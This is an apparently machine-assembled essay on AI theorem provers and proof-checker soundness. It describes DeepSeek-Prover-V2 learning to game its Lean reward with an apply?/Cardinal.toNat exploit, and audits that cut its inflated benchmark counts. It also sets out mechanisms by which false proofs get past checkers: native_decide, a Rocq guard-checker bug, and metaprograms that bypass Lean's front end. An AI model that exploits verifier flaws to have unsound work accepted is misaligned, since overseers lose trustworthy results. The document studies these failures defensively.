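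Wang Jingting noticed the problem on 1 May 2025, the day after the release. The paper's appendix printed two proofs that the 7B model wrote for problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. Both used `apply?`, and Wang found nothing else of substance in them. One theorem bounds the size of any block of 1s in a matrix whose entries are 1 and −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. The supposed proof never uses the orthogonality. It converts the numbers with `Cardinal.toNat`, a function meant for the sizes of possibly infinite sets, and then calls `apply?`. The conversion has no mathematical purpose, but it introduces an unresolved universe, as `Type*` does in Zhu's example.

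Users then tested the 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had published and found one more case. The theorem is that if n nonnegative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. This follows from the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. The model's proof began with that inequality but misstated it. Zhu pointed out that the exponent 1/m used division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0 whenever m is greater than 1. Anything to the power 0 is 1, so the misstated inequality means that the average of any two or more nonnegative numbers is at least 1. Two zeros are a counterexample, so the step that `apply?` had closed has no valid proof.

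This faulty proof did not affect DeepSeek's headline score of 88.9%, because that score covers only the test half of miniF2F and the theorem is in the validation half. Ren and colleagues used the validation half in training and collected most of their results on it then, so later versions of the model were probably trained on the faulty proof.

### Whether the model learned the exploit

Zhu at first thought the combination was a coincidence. He changed his mind because the 7B model used `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". Xin had seen no `apply?` in proofs by the previous prover. Ren and colleagues noticed that the 7B model often used `Cardinal.toNat` and that the 671B model did not. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they reported that the technique appeared to help the 7B model solve certain problems. The 7B model had solved 13 Putnam problems that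 the 671B model had not, which raised the total solved from 49 to 62 out of 658. Zhu suspected that every use of `Cardinal.toNat` was the same error.

Jason Rute wondered why the model didn't use the trick everywhere, since the trick could "prove" any theorem. Leni Aniva suggested that training had stopped before the trick became dominant. This is plausible, because an exploit gives only a small advantage on problems the model can already solve. But DeepSeek had not published the model's reasoning or its training records, and Rute noted elsewhere that the model may have treated `apply?` as a legitimate step. Reward seems very likely to have made the pattern more common, but there is no evidence that the model understood it was cheating.

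The larger model's 49 solutions were less suspicious, and Rute expected that number to change little. Later work, including the 2026 audit, cites DeepSeek's paper as having reported the exploit, so a revised version may have corrected the "skill discovery" passage.

### Which checks would have caught it

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, explained which of the available checks would have exposed the faulty proofs. The table also includes results for a false proof by `native_decide` in a Lean version before 4.29. The SafeVerify tool compares a submitted proof with a file containing the expected statement and allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

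| Check | Faulty `apply?` proof in Lean 4.9.0 | False proof by `native_decide` |
|---|---|---|
| Reading Lean's messages | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Searching the source for `sorry` | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Axiom report | Gives an error, because the theorem does not exist | Lists `ofReduceBool` |
| `lean4checker` | Accepts the file, because the theorem is not in it | Rejects it, along with every other native proof |
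| SafeVerify | Rejects it, because the theorem is missing | Rejects it, along with every other native proof |

Zhu found another error that affected axiom reports. In Lean 4.19.0, if a theorem combined an unresolved universe with `sorry`, its axiom report listed no axioms. A harness that relied only on axiom reports would therefore have been unsafe in this version, though safe in the older one. Lean did print an error message, which a harness that reads messages would have caught, so Zhu recommended checking both messages and axiom reports.

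Ammanamanchi and colleagues suggest that comparator, the tool for checking untrusted submissions, would not solve the `apply?` problem. This seems doubtful, because comparator needs to find the required theorem in the exported result. Rob Lewis's grading program for student homework, which makes a similar comparison, reported that the theorem was missing.

Sources disagree about when Lean's developers fixed the error. Zhu found it in versions up to 4.12.0, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that version 4.20.0 fixed it. A test by Kim Morrison explains part of the difference. In version 4.15.0, Lean no longer lost the faulty theorem and recorded that it contained a `sorry`, but `apply?` still filled the gap.

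### The 2026 audit on PutnamBench

Vamshi and Yang (August 2026), of the University of Maryland, published a systematic audit of this behaviour in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*. The paper compares two ways of getting proofs out of an existing model without training it further. In plain sampling, the model generates a fixed number of independent proofs. In the paper's tree search, the model first proposes possible next steps in ordinary English, then writes several complete Lean proofs based on each step. A step scores higher if more of its proofs pass Lean and if the model, prompted separately, rates the step as promising. The search then makes more attempts at high-scoring steps.

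They tested three provers, including the 7B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, on the 659 problems of PutnamBench. For every proof that compiled, they ran `#print axioms` and looked for `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`. These are the results for the DeepSeek model:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted proof | Removed by the audit | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
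| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

The audit reversed the ranking of the two models. With tree search and 128 attempts, the DeepSeek model appeared to solve 44 problems, compared with 36 for Goedel-Prover-V2-8B. After the audit, the DeepSeek model's count fell to 25, while Goedel-Prover kept all 36.

Tree search rewards steps whose proofs compile, so it could direct more attempts towards an exploit that works. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the counts to the search procedure, and they suggest only that it could multiply an exploit the model already had. Their figures support this caution. At 128 attempts, the audit removed 44% of the accepted proofs from plain sampling and 43% from tree search. The search seems to have found more proofs that passed the audit and more that failed it. At 32 attempts the shares were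 31% and 41%, but a difference of a few proofs in a single run is weak evidence.

No accepted proof by Goedel-Prover or by the third model, a 7B version of Kimina Prover, depended on `sorryAx`. The DeepSeek model's exploit also failed on two physics benchmarks. On one of them, the exploit's pattern appeared in attempts at only one of 200 problems, and none of those attempts compiled. Vamshi and Yang think the model did not know the physics definitions well enough to write the surrounding code the exploit needs.

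The paper's explanation of how the proofs got through is less convincing. It attributes them to the error from Lean 4.9.0, but the experiments used Lean 4.15.0. In the main example, a 1997 Putnam problem about towers of powers, the axiom report lists `sorryAx`. The old error would have left no theorem to report on. According to the paper, the harness scanned the source for `sorry`. A text scan would miss a placeholder inserted by `apply?`, which may be the whole explanation.

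The audit was not designed to find false proofs that used native evaluation. Vamshi and Yang removed a proof only if it depended on `sorryAx`, and a proof by `native_decide` normally depends on `ofReduceBool` instead. They collected axiom reports that would show how often each model used native evaluation, but did not publish those counts.

### native_decide in published proofs

`native_decide` appears in proofs by AI systems. In May 2025, GasStationManager ran SafeVerify on Kimina Prover's published miniF2F solutions (*A more robust RL pipeline?*, 2025). SafeVerify rejected 11 of them for using the tactic and passed the rest. GasStationManager asked OpenAI's o3 to explain one of the 11, which turned out to be counting the elements of a small set. Justin Asher said that the tactic seemed fairly common in proofs by the Kimina models.

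The uses by Aristotle and Claude Opus 4.5 that GasStationManager reported in December were also mostly small computations and seemed benign. This is one user's judgement, but the AI agent managed to replace native steps with ordinary proofs, which shows that the statements proved by running compiled code were true in the cases it tried.

There appears to be no published case of a model learning to prove something false through native evaluation, probably partly because easier exploits were available. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) gives examples of cheating proofs of a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. One replaces the theorem with a trivial statement of the same name, another uses the command `#exit` to make Lean stop reading before it reaches the real theorem, and a third declares `False` as an axiom. None requires knowledge of compiler bugs, and each works on any theorem if the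 harness lacks the relevant checks. As developers close these loopholes, models could turn to exploiting errors in native evaluation, unless the same checks also exclude native proofs.

The lack of a known case is also weak evidence because few people are looking for one. Developers publish successful proofs and benchmark scores, but rarely the millions of attempts made during training. A false lemma proved by `native_decide` in a long proof of a true theorem would be easy to overlook, as the faulty inequality in DeepSeek's proof shows.

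### What developers check during training

Ren and colleagues reward a proof if Lean verifies it, and *Leanabell-Prover* rewards it if Lean validates it in full. These definitions don't ban or penalize `native_decide` or require an axiom report, so any such rule would have to be part of the harness. If DeepSeek's harness worked as Xin described, it probably had no such rule, because a native proof normally compiles without a warning.

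The best evidence for Kimina Prover and Aristotle is their published solutions, which include native proofs. Their developers therefore did not reject every native proof at the final check. They probably did not strictly ban them during training either, since a ban would have discouraged the tactic. But the published proofs are not enough to determine whether training made the tactic more common or the models had picked it up from human-written Lean code.

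By 2026, stricter checks during training had become a selling point. *AXLE* (2026) presents a cloud service for checking Lean proofs and warns that a checker that accepts `sorry`, unsound axioms or altered theorems would teach a model to game its reward. The service also isolates each proof to keep a malformed attempt from corrupting later checks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend that harnesses disallow or carefully restrict `native_decide`, and that developers apply the strictest possible verification to the reward itself.

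A ban would be simple to enforce. The harness would give a native proof a reward of 0, and training would gradually make the tactic rarer. This would probably do little harm on competition problems. Kimina Prover used the tactic in 11 solutions to a benchmark of 488 problems, and the model could probably find ordinary proofs for some of those. A ban would do much more harm to a model trained to verify software, which relies heavily on tactics such as `bv_decide`.

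Checking every proof thoroughly also takes time, and training produces thousands of proofs at each step. Rute proposed using a fast checker during training and periodically running a slower, more rigorous one to catch what the fast one missed. All published results would have to pass the rigorous checker. This would prevent false benchmark claims, but a model could still learn bad habits between rigorous checks. GasStationManager preferred to use the safest available checks from the start, since repairing a model after training could waste far more computing time than the checks would use.

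### Repairs in Lean

Lean's developers can also remove the errors. In the discussion that Rute started, Zwarich's plan for `native_decide` prioritized errors that were likely to come up in training on Mathlib over those that only a deliberate attacker would find.

This order is sensible for a small team, but reinforcement learning blurs the distinction. A model can accidentally produce an exploit that looks deliberate, and reward will then make the exploit more frequent. One model combined `apply?` with the sizes of infinite sets, which few people would have predicted.

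A repair also helps only developers who upgrade. DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, which was about nine months old when the prover came out. Developers have a strong reason to stay with an old version, because Mathlib changes constantly and a model trained on one version often uses names that no longer exist in later ones. When a user moved DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions to Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed, mostly for this reason. Vamshi and Yang cite a measurement in which a larger Goedel-Prover scored 90% on miniF2F with an old version of Mathlib and 80% with a newer one. A company that upgrades may therefore see its model's score drop by ten points, while a competitor on an older, less secure version keeps its score.

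Morrison's request that AI systems have `native_decide` off by default avoids this difficulty because it works with any version of Lean. Users could still turn the tactic on for computations that need it. In the same discussion, Morrison hoped that new automation in 2026 would produce efficient kernel-checked proofs of the small computations that models use `native_decide` for, which would remove most of the need for it in those cases.

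### False theorems as an alarm

GasStationManager doubted that stricter checks would be enough, because any checker may contain an error, training rewards a model for finding it, and nobody gets a warning when that happens. One proposed remedy was to put canaries, statements known to be false, among the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of one, the developers know that the checking has failed. They could also include a statement and its negation and watch for proofs of both.

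Rute thought this would be harder with language models than with older automatic provers, because a model may not seriously attempt an obviously false statement. The canaries would have to look plausible. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model that a canary exposes, they may select models that exploit errors only where there is no canary.

To detect errors in native evaluation, the canaries would also have to be decidable by a program. A false theorem about continuous functions would not expose a compiler bug unless the model had already used the bug to prove `False`. A false equation between 64-bit integers, like the one in Irving's report, could expose the bug directly. But developers could test many such equations without a model, much as Böving suggested with fuzzing.

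GasStationManager also tried having other language models read the proofs without access to Lean. Both o3 and Claude Opus 4 identified the `apply?` line in DeepSeek's faulty miniF2F proof as a gap. But Zhu found that o3 also reported several nonexistent errors and that Opus 4 missed the faulty exponent. Both models rejected a valid DeepSeek proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. They had trouble following a chain of tactics that relied on heavy computation. They would probably find a proof by native evaluation at least as hard to judge, since the source shows only the statement and the name of the tactic.

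## Errors found with the help of language models in 2026

In 2026 several people also used language models to look for errors in proof assistants on purpose, or to review code, and found errors in Rocq, Lean and `nanoda`. A ban on native evaluation protects users from some of these errors but not others, depending on which component was wrong.

### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

Tristan Stérin started by testing Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary proofs in February (Stérin 2026, *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*). The model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas in a Rocq proof about BB(4), the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with four states can take before it stops. Of its proofs, 70% were shorter than the originals. It also proved in Lean that a program in the toy language Fractran runs forever.

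In March, Stérin directed the same model to search for proofs of `False`. Stérin reported seven in Rocq, two in `nanoda` and none in Lean's official kernel.

At least one of the Rocq proofs exploits a bug in the guard checker, the part of the kernel that checks that recursive functions terminate. The guard checker normally accepts a recursive call only if its argument is a piece of the original argument, as when `evenb` goes from `S (S k)` to `k`. But a function can pass itself to a second function, which makes the call. If the second function is a plain definition, the guard checker unfolds it and finds the call. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-72705 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the guard checker did not follow the call if the second function was itself recursive. The second function could therefore apply the first to a value that was no smaller, and the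 recursion might never end.

VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, explains that this error allows a type P that is equal by computation to its own negation, "not P". A proof of "not P" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of `False`. Because the two types are equal, every proof of P is also such a function, and applying it to itself gives `False`. This argument is a proof of "not P", so it is also a proof of P, and applying it to itself gives a proof of `False` with no assumptions.

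A second error concerned mutually recursive functions nested inside another recursive function. The guard checker assumed that certain arguments stayed the same from call to call, without checking the calls between these functions. NVD dates this error to Coq 8.20 and describes the result as a value equal to its own successor. Stérin probably found this error too, because both errors have the same fix and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72703* lists the second under the issue number just before that of the first.

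Neither proof calls `vm_compute` or `native_compute`, so if both are among Stérin's seven, at most five of those could have depended on a fast evaluator. Neither needs axioms or unsafe settings, and `Print Assumptions` reports no assumptions for either. The developers fixed both errors in version 9.2.0, which Rocq (2026) announced at the end of March.

Rechecking with `coqchk` probably wouldn't have helped, because `coqchk` reuses much of the kernel's code. It is more useful for files whose author has hidden that a check was switched off, such as the module VulnCheck describes.

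The count of seven to none is partly due to a difference in design. Lean translates recursive functions into a basic recursion principle before they reach the kernel, so its kernel has no guard checker that could contain errors. The kernel does have complicated code for data types, and the most serious Lean error of the summer was found there.

### An overflow in Lean's runtime

In April, Kiran Gopinathan tested `lean-zip`, a program that already came with a proof. It is a Lean version of zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted the library, passed its tests and then proved the code correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

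Gopinathan describes the test in the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Before giving the code to a Claude agent, Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program on altered files to look for crashes. In about 19 hours, they ran it almost 106 million times and found four inputs that crashed it. None of the crashes came from a memory error in `lean-zip` itself.

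The crashes revealed two bugs. One was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. It used the file size given in the archive's header without checking it, so a tiny archive could make the program request more memory than any computer has.

The other bug was in the runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, since it needs 24 for bookkeeping. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes for an array meant to hold 2⁶⁴ − 1, and data read into the array overwrites the memory after it. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to the nightly build of 11 April, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote.

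A Lean proof that only Lean's own kernel has checked assumes a correct runtime, because the kernel itself uses that runtime. Gopinathan concluded that every Lean proof makes this assumption, but proofs rechecked by `nanoda` do not, since `nanoda` is written in Rust and does not use Lean's runtime.

Native evaluation depends on the runtime more directly, because the program's answer becomes part of the proof. In the 2025 discussion that Rute started, Robin Arnez suggested defining a compiler bug as something that lets `native_decide` prove `False` under otherwise sound conditions. The overflow would not easily meet that definition, because Gopinathan found it in the functions that read files and fetch random bytes, which a pure Lean function is no longer supposed to be able to run. Someone would also have to make the program return a wrong answer instead of crashing. No one is known to have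 used this bug to prove a false theorem.

A malicious Lean file can run code while Lean builds it. That code could use the overflow to corrupt the kernel's memory, with or without native evaluation. But it could also change that memory without any overflow, so the bug adds little to what this kind of attacker could already do.

### A refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with the help of AI and containing no `sorry`. Both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of `nanoda` accepted it.

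Kumar, a co-author of Candle, the verified relative of HOL Light, did not claim to have settled the conjecture. According to the essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, he used the false proof to publicize his company, which builds on Candle. Anyone who reviewed the proof could see the cheat, and Claude could also detect it.

The error was in the way Lean's kernel handles nested inductive types, such as this one:

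```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree here is a node with a list of smaller trees. The type is nested because `Tree` appears inside another type, `List`. The kernel creates an auxiliary type, in effect a copy of `List` that can only contain trees. It then checks `Tree` and the copy as if the user had defined them together.

Now suppose the outer type has a phantom parameter, which is one that its contents never mention. For example, `Labelled u α` might hold a value of type α, with `u` only labelling the unit of measurement. If a definition contains `Labelled metre Tree`, the auxiliary type only needs to hold a tree, so `metre` disappears from it. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but never checked `metre`. An author could therefore replace `metre` with an expression that breaks the typing rules, and use it to prove `False`.

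Nobody could have done this by accident. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Lean's front end does check the argument and rejects the bad expression. Getting past it requires a metaprogram, a program that runs while Lean processes the file, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Comparator did not catch the error, because it replays proofs through the same kernel. Its list of permitted axioms did not help either, since the proof needed no extra axiom.

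The week-old version of `nanoda` accepted the proof because of an unrelated error. It checked the phantom argument but did not verify the type name in a projection, an expression that reads one field of a record. As a result, the same bad expression in Kumar's proof got past both checkers.

Jeremy Chen had reported the error in `nanoda`, and the checker's developer had fixed it, a week before anyone reported the error in Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that his model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner suggested that both errors became known in the same month because models had become good enough to find them.

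Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day. Lean4Lean had the same kernel error because Carneiro had carried over its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Only an up-to-date `nanoda` would have rejected the proof.

De Moura concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed two different errors in two programs. A second checker protects well against honest mistakes. If each checker wrongly accepts one proof in a million and their errors are unrelated, both will wrongly accept the same proof about once in a trillion. But an attacker who can find one error in each checker can design a proof that uses both, so a second checker roughly doubles the attacker's work instead of multiplying it by a million.

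### More errors in Lean's kernel

Six days before the Collatz error was fixed, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix another kernel error, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check whether the value of an opaque definition contained free variables, which are names that have no meaning outside the place that introduced them. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, exploiting this requires a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has "other, blunter, ways" to get a bad proof accepted. The error did not affect Comparator.

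After the Collatz proof, the developers went through the kernel looking for similar problems. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0, of 10 August, list twelve kernel changes, including the repairs for Hulin's and Kumar's errors:

| Type of change | Number | How many could affect comparator users |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a soundness bug | 5 | 2 |
| Repair of a possible soundness bug | 1 | 0 |
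| Stricter checks and other improvements | 6 | none known |

The second bug that could affect comparator users involved `Prop`, the universe of statements. The kernel has special rules for types in `Prop`, and it failed to recognize that some universe expressions could mean `Prop`.

Stérin's search in March found no proof of `False` in Lean's kernel. Four months later, other people had found several soundness bugs, some of which were very probably already in the kernel in March. An unsuccessful search by one model is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is sound, and it gets weaker each time a better model comes out.

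### Paulson on large kernels

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote about the Collatz proof on his blog, Machine Logic. He insisted that he was not gloating, noting that soundness bugs have turned up in Isabelle too and that someone might find a monstrous new one tomorrow. But he thought the episode had lessons, and his title, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is a criticism of how much Lean's kernel has to do.

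Paulson has long favoured the LCF approach, which Isabelle and HOL Light both follow. In *Computational Logic*, Paulson (2017) credits the approach to Robin Milner and stresses that users can write their own code to construct proofs without compromising correctness.

When a user defines a data type such as `Tree` in Isabelle/HOL, code outside the kernel constructs it from simpler types and proves the properties that users rely on. If that code did not account for a phantom parameter, it would fail to produce a proof, and the user would see an error message. Lean's kernel generates the corresponding rules itself, without proving them from anything simpler, so a missing check there can make a false theorem provable.

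Lean's larger kernel can run a program on trees because it includes the rules for how trees are built, and proof by reflection depends on this computation. Isabelle has no built-in conversion test of that kind, so its users have to use the slow simplifier or `eval`. A smaller kernel leaves less room for errors like the one behind the Collatz proof, but it also makes native evaluation more tempting.

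De Moura described the Collatz error as an implementation bug and "not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". This is true as far as anyone knows, but it doesn't answer the complaint about size, because a kernel with more code has more places for implementation bugs. It is also hard to say exactly what the implementation should do for nested types. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* points out that they are among the last parts missing from the effort to verify Lean4Lean, and describes it as unfortunate that Lean's logic is partly defined by whatever its kernel accepts.

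Lean FRO has responded by adding checks and checkers. In the release notes for version 4.32.2, it promised to invest in "more hardening, more testing and more independent implementations". Breitner has also begun `lean-inductive-models`, a project that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler forms. A verified kernel for a simpler logic could then check the translations, which is closer to what Isabelle does.

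### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a very long proof in the 1990s. In August 2026 Anthropic had Claude formalize the theorem in Lean, largely without human help. The result depends on 29,511 smaller theorems, which Anthropic had rechecked.

In September the security company Trail of Bits showed a Lean proof of the same theorem that was short enough to fit in a screenshot. The proof relied on an error that the company came across while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the error is in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a low-level function that cuts a piece out of a string. Given a request for one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition correctly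 returns the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole original string.

Ordinary evaluation therefore proves that the piece is empty, while native evaluation proves that it contains text. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from this contradiction.

The contradiction requires native evaluation. Trail of Bits makes clear that the kernel was not at fault, since it correctly derived the theorem from what it was given. The error is the same kind as the one in `String.next` that Lean's developers had fixed a year earlier.

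Lean's editor showed the usual blue check marks beside the theorem. The axiom report was more informative:

```
[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound,
 flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1]
```

The fourth axiom records the result of the native computation, and it is false. Tracing it to its source shows that it is a claim about a short piece of text, which has no obvious relevance to a proof about powers of whole numbers.

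About 90 minutes after the report, a Lean developer proposed a fix for part of the problem, a memory error in the compiled function. The fix was added to Lean an hour and a half later. The two versions of the function still gave different results, and another contributor corrected that within five days. Every stable Lean release up to 4.33.1 has the error, and 4.34.0-rc1 was the first release without it.

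Trail of Bits recommends more work on Lean4Lean and other alternative kernels. That would help against errors like the one behind the Collatz proof, but not here, because the theorem does follow from its axioms. The user has to reject the fourth axiom, which comparator's usual settings do automatically.

### Which errors a ban removes

| Error | Faulty component | Needs native evaluation? | Would the axiom report or another checker show it? | Fix |
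|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed recursive calls | Rocq's kernel (guard checker) | No | Not the axiom report, and probably not `coqchk` | Rocq 9.2.0 |
| Overflow in array sizes | Lean's runtime | No false theorem known | Nothing to show | Awaiting approval in April |
| Free variables in opaque definitions | Lean's kernel | No | Comparator is not affected | Lean 4.32.1 |
| Phantom parameters | Lean's kernel | No | Not the axiom report; current `nanoda` rejects the proof, but Lean4Lean and older `nanoda` versions do not | Lean 4.32.2 |
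| String slicing | Compiled code for a library function | Yes | The axiom report lists a `native_decide` axiom | Lean 4.34.0-rc1 |

Of these errors, a ban on native evaluation would have blocked only the string-slicing proof. It would also have blocked the false result for 0 − 1 in 2025 and most of the other earlier failures of `native_decide`. It would not have prevented the kernel errors. A ban would stop a program corrupted by the overflow from supplying a step in a proof, but the kernel would still run on the faulty runtime.

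Errors in `native_decide` attract less attention than kernel errors because Lean users already expect them, so the table does not show that kernels are more dangerous than native evaluation. When someone reported a possible `native_decide` error in the array functions in December 2025, Eric Wieser renamed the discussion to draw less notice, explaining that the tactic is "well-known to have soundness bugs". A proof of `False` in the kernel, by contrast, leads to an emergency release, so people who search for errors with language models have good reason to concentrate on kernels.

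The errors also differ in how easy they are to run into. Kumar's and Hulin's both required a metaprogram written to deceive, while the string-slicing error needed only a library function, an unusual number and a common tactic. An honest user is unlikely to choose that number, but a model rewarded for any accepted proof could find it by trial and error if its developers allow native proofs.

### A wager on the next error

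Max and Thomas, who wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, have bet $256 on whether a false proof will fool experts. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but is flawed, and at least two experienced Lean programmers need 48 hours or more to find the flaw. A proof that subtly misstates its theorem also counts. Comparator's usual settings reject proofs that use native evaluation, so the bet concerns errors that can still occur when native evaluation is banned.

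Max's main reason is that companies have a strong incentive to train models on Lean with reinforcement learning, which regularly produces models that cheat. OpenAI has reported several soundness bugs to Lean FRO, and Max notes that it is unclear whether people at OpenAI looked for all of them or found some because a model was exploiting them during training.

Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them. But he doubts that an exploit could survive two days of expert attention, because Lean offers many ways to inspect a proof. For example, if someone prints Kumar's definition as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean, the front end rejects it before it reaches the kernel. A program could run the same test on every definition in a large proof. Even trying to inspect Kumar's definition in the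 editor produces an error.

Thomas worries more about long files. An expert can read a short file closely enough to find almost any trick, but a model can easily write 100 million lines and hide a small exploit among them. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem already has 13 million lines.

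## Attempts to keep the speed with less to trust

Mathlib and comparator reject results from compiled code, which excludes proofs that need its speed. Several groups have tried to recover some of that speed without trusting an ordinary compiler. The most thorough approach is to prove that the evaluator returns only results the logic could have derived without it.

### Candle's verified evaluator

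Candle uses the same logic as HOL Light. Its developers defined its kernel as functions in HOL4 and proved there that every theorem Candle produces follows from the rules of inference. A tool then translated these functions into CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler, and proved that the resulting program matches them. Anyone who extends Candle's kernel has to extend this proof too.

Abrahamsson and Myreen (2023), in *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle*, did this for a new kernel function that runs programs. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, Verified Computation for HOL ITPs*, describe it in more detail and add a version for HOL4. If a user asks for the value of `sum [5; 9; 1]`, Candle does the following:

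1. It translates the expression into a simpler internal form.
2. An interpreter runs it, using CakeML's built-in integer arithmetic.
3. Candle translates the answer back and returns the theorem `sum [5; 9; 1] = 15`.

HOL Light would have to derive this theorem by many small rewriting steps. It represents even the number 5 as an expression, `Bit1 (Bit0 (Bit1 0))`, which lists the binary digits from the right. Candle skips these steps because its soundness proof shows that a derivation always exists.

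The first version of the evaluator could only add two numbers, and its proof shows how the method works. Write num(n) for the binary expression for n, and suc(n) for the chain of n successors applied to 0. The proof has two lemmas. One says that num(n) equals suc(n), and the other, by induction on m, that adding two chains gives the right chain. Together they give

```
num(m) + num(n) = suc(m) + suc(n) = suc(m + n) = num(m + n)
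```

The last `+` is the actual addition that the interpreter performs. The first is a symbol in Candle's logic, which a user could have defined to mean something else. Candle therefore requires the user to supply theorems such as 0 + n = n with each call, and the kernel checks that they are the ones the proof assumes. Lean's `implemented_by` annotation likewise connects a symbol to a program, but it requires no theorems.

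Later versions can also run recursive functions, which the user supplies as proved equations. All data must be a number or a pair of smaller pieces of data. Every operation has a defined result for every input, so Candle doesn't need anything like ACL2's guards. For example, taking the first half of a number gives 0, and adding a pair to 3 gives 3. A program that runs forever is also harmless because it never produces a theorem.

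Abrahamsson and colleagues compared the evaluator with three older ones that justify every step through the kernel:

| Program | Candle | HOL4, old evaluator | HOL Light | Isabelle, `code_simp` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial of 1,024 | under 1 ms | 127 s | 17.6 s | 2,451 s |
| Primes up to 2,048 | 9 ms | 24.2 s | 83.4 s | 132 s |
| Reversing a list of 2,048 numbers 1,000 times | 0.1 s | 9.5 s | 4,203 s | 791 s |
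| 1,000 steps of the Game of Life on a 100 × 100 grid | 8.0 s | 568 s | 14,623 s | 1,466 s |

Candle is about 70 times faster than HOL4's old evaluator on the Game of Life, which involves little arithmetic, and more than 100,000 times faster on the factorial. The comparison leaves out Isabelle's `eval` because `eval` bypasses the kernel. It shows how much time Candle saves by not proving each step, but not how close Candle comes to the speed of native evaluation. Candle interprets the program instead of compiling it to machine code, and Abrahamsson and colleagues think it is fast enough that compiling isn't yet worth the effort.

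A Candle user still has to trust the formal definition of the logic, the processor model that CakeML's proofs assume, and HOL4, which checked the soundness proof. Using the evaluator doesn't require trusting anything else.

### A copy in HOL4

HOL4's kernel has no such proof. Abrahamsson and colleagues copied the evaluator into it by hand, in Standard ML, and consider the copy trustworthy because they changed so little. They translated numbers differently because HOL4 writes them with the digits 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1. They also added an equation for dividing by zero, which HOL4 lacked, to match Candle. The proof for Candle does not cover these changes.

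Few people would want to write programs using only numbers and pairs, so a tool outside the kernel translates ordinary HOL4 functions and proves each translation correct. The tool can't translate functions that take arbitrary functions as arguments, but for common cases, such as applying `add1` to every entry of a list, it creates a copy of the list-mapping function with `add1` built in.

The main test was the CakeML compiler, which HOL4 runs inside its logic to get a verified executable. Producing the version for 64-bit x86 processors used to take about 14.5 hours and now takes about 45 minutes. A full set of regression tests went from 2.5 days to less than one, even though it now covers an extra type of processor. The type inferencer improved most, from about two hours to under a second, after a one-time translation that takes less than two minutes.

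That run of the type inferencer is part of Candle's soundness proof, so the proof that the original evaluator is correct appears to depend on HOL4's unverified copy of it. Anyone can repeat the run with the old evaluator in two hours, which makes this dependence less serious than it seems.

### MetaRocq and CertiRocq

Rocq's developers have a harder task, since their logic is more complicated and their kernel already contains three evaluators. In *MetaRocq*, Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues (2025) put the kernel at about 18,000 lines and count the virtual machine, native evaluation and OCaml's compiler and runtime as part of what users trust. The project defines Rocq's logic inside Rocq and proves a new checker correct. The definitions of typing, reduction and comparison take about 1,000 lines, so a reader has much less to examine, although the whole project has about 250,000 lines.

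MetaRocq's conversion test returns either a proof that two expressions are equal by computation or a proof that they are not. The test reduces both expressions until their outermost shape is clear, compares the shapes, and then compares the parts.

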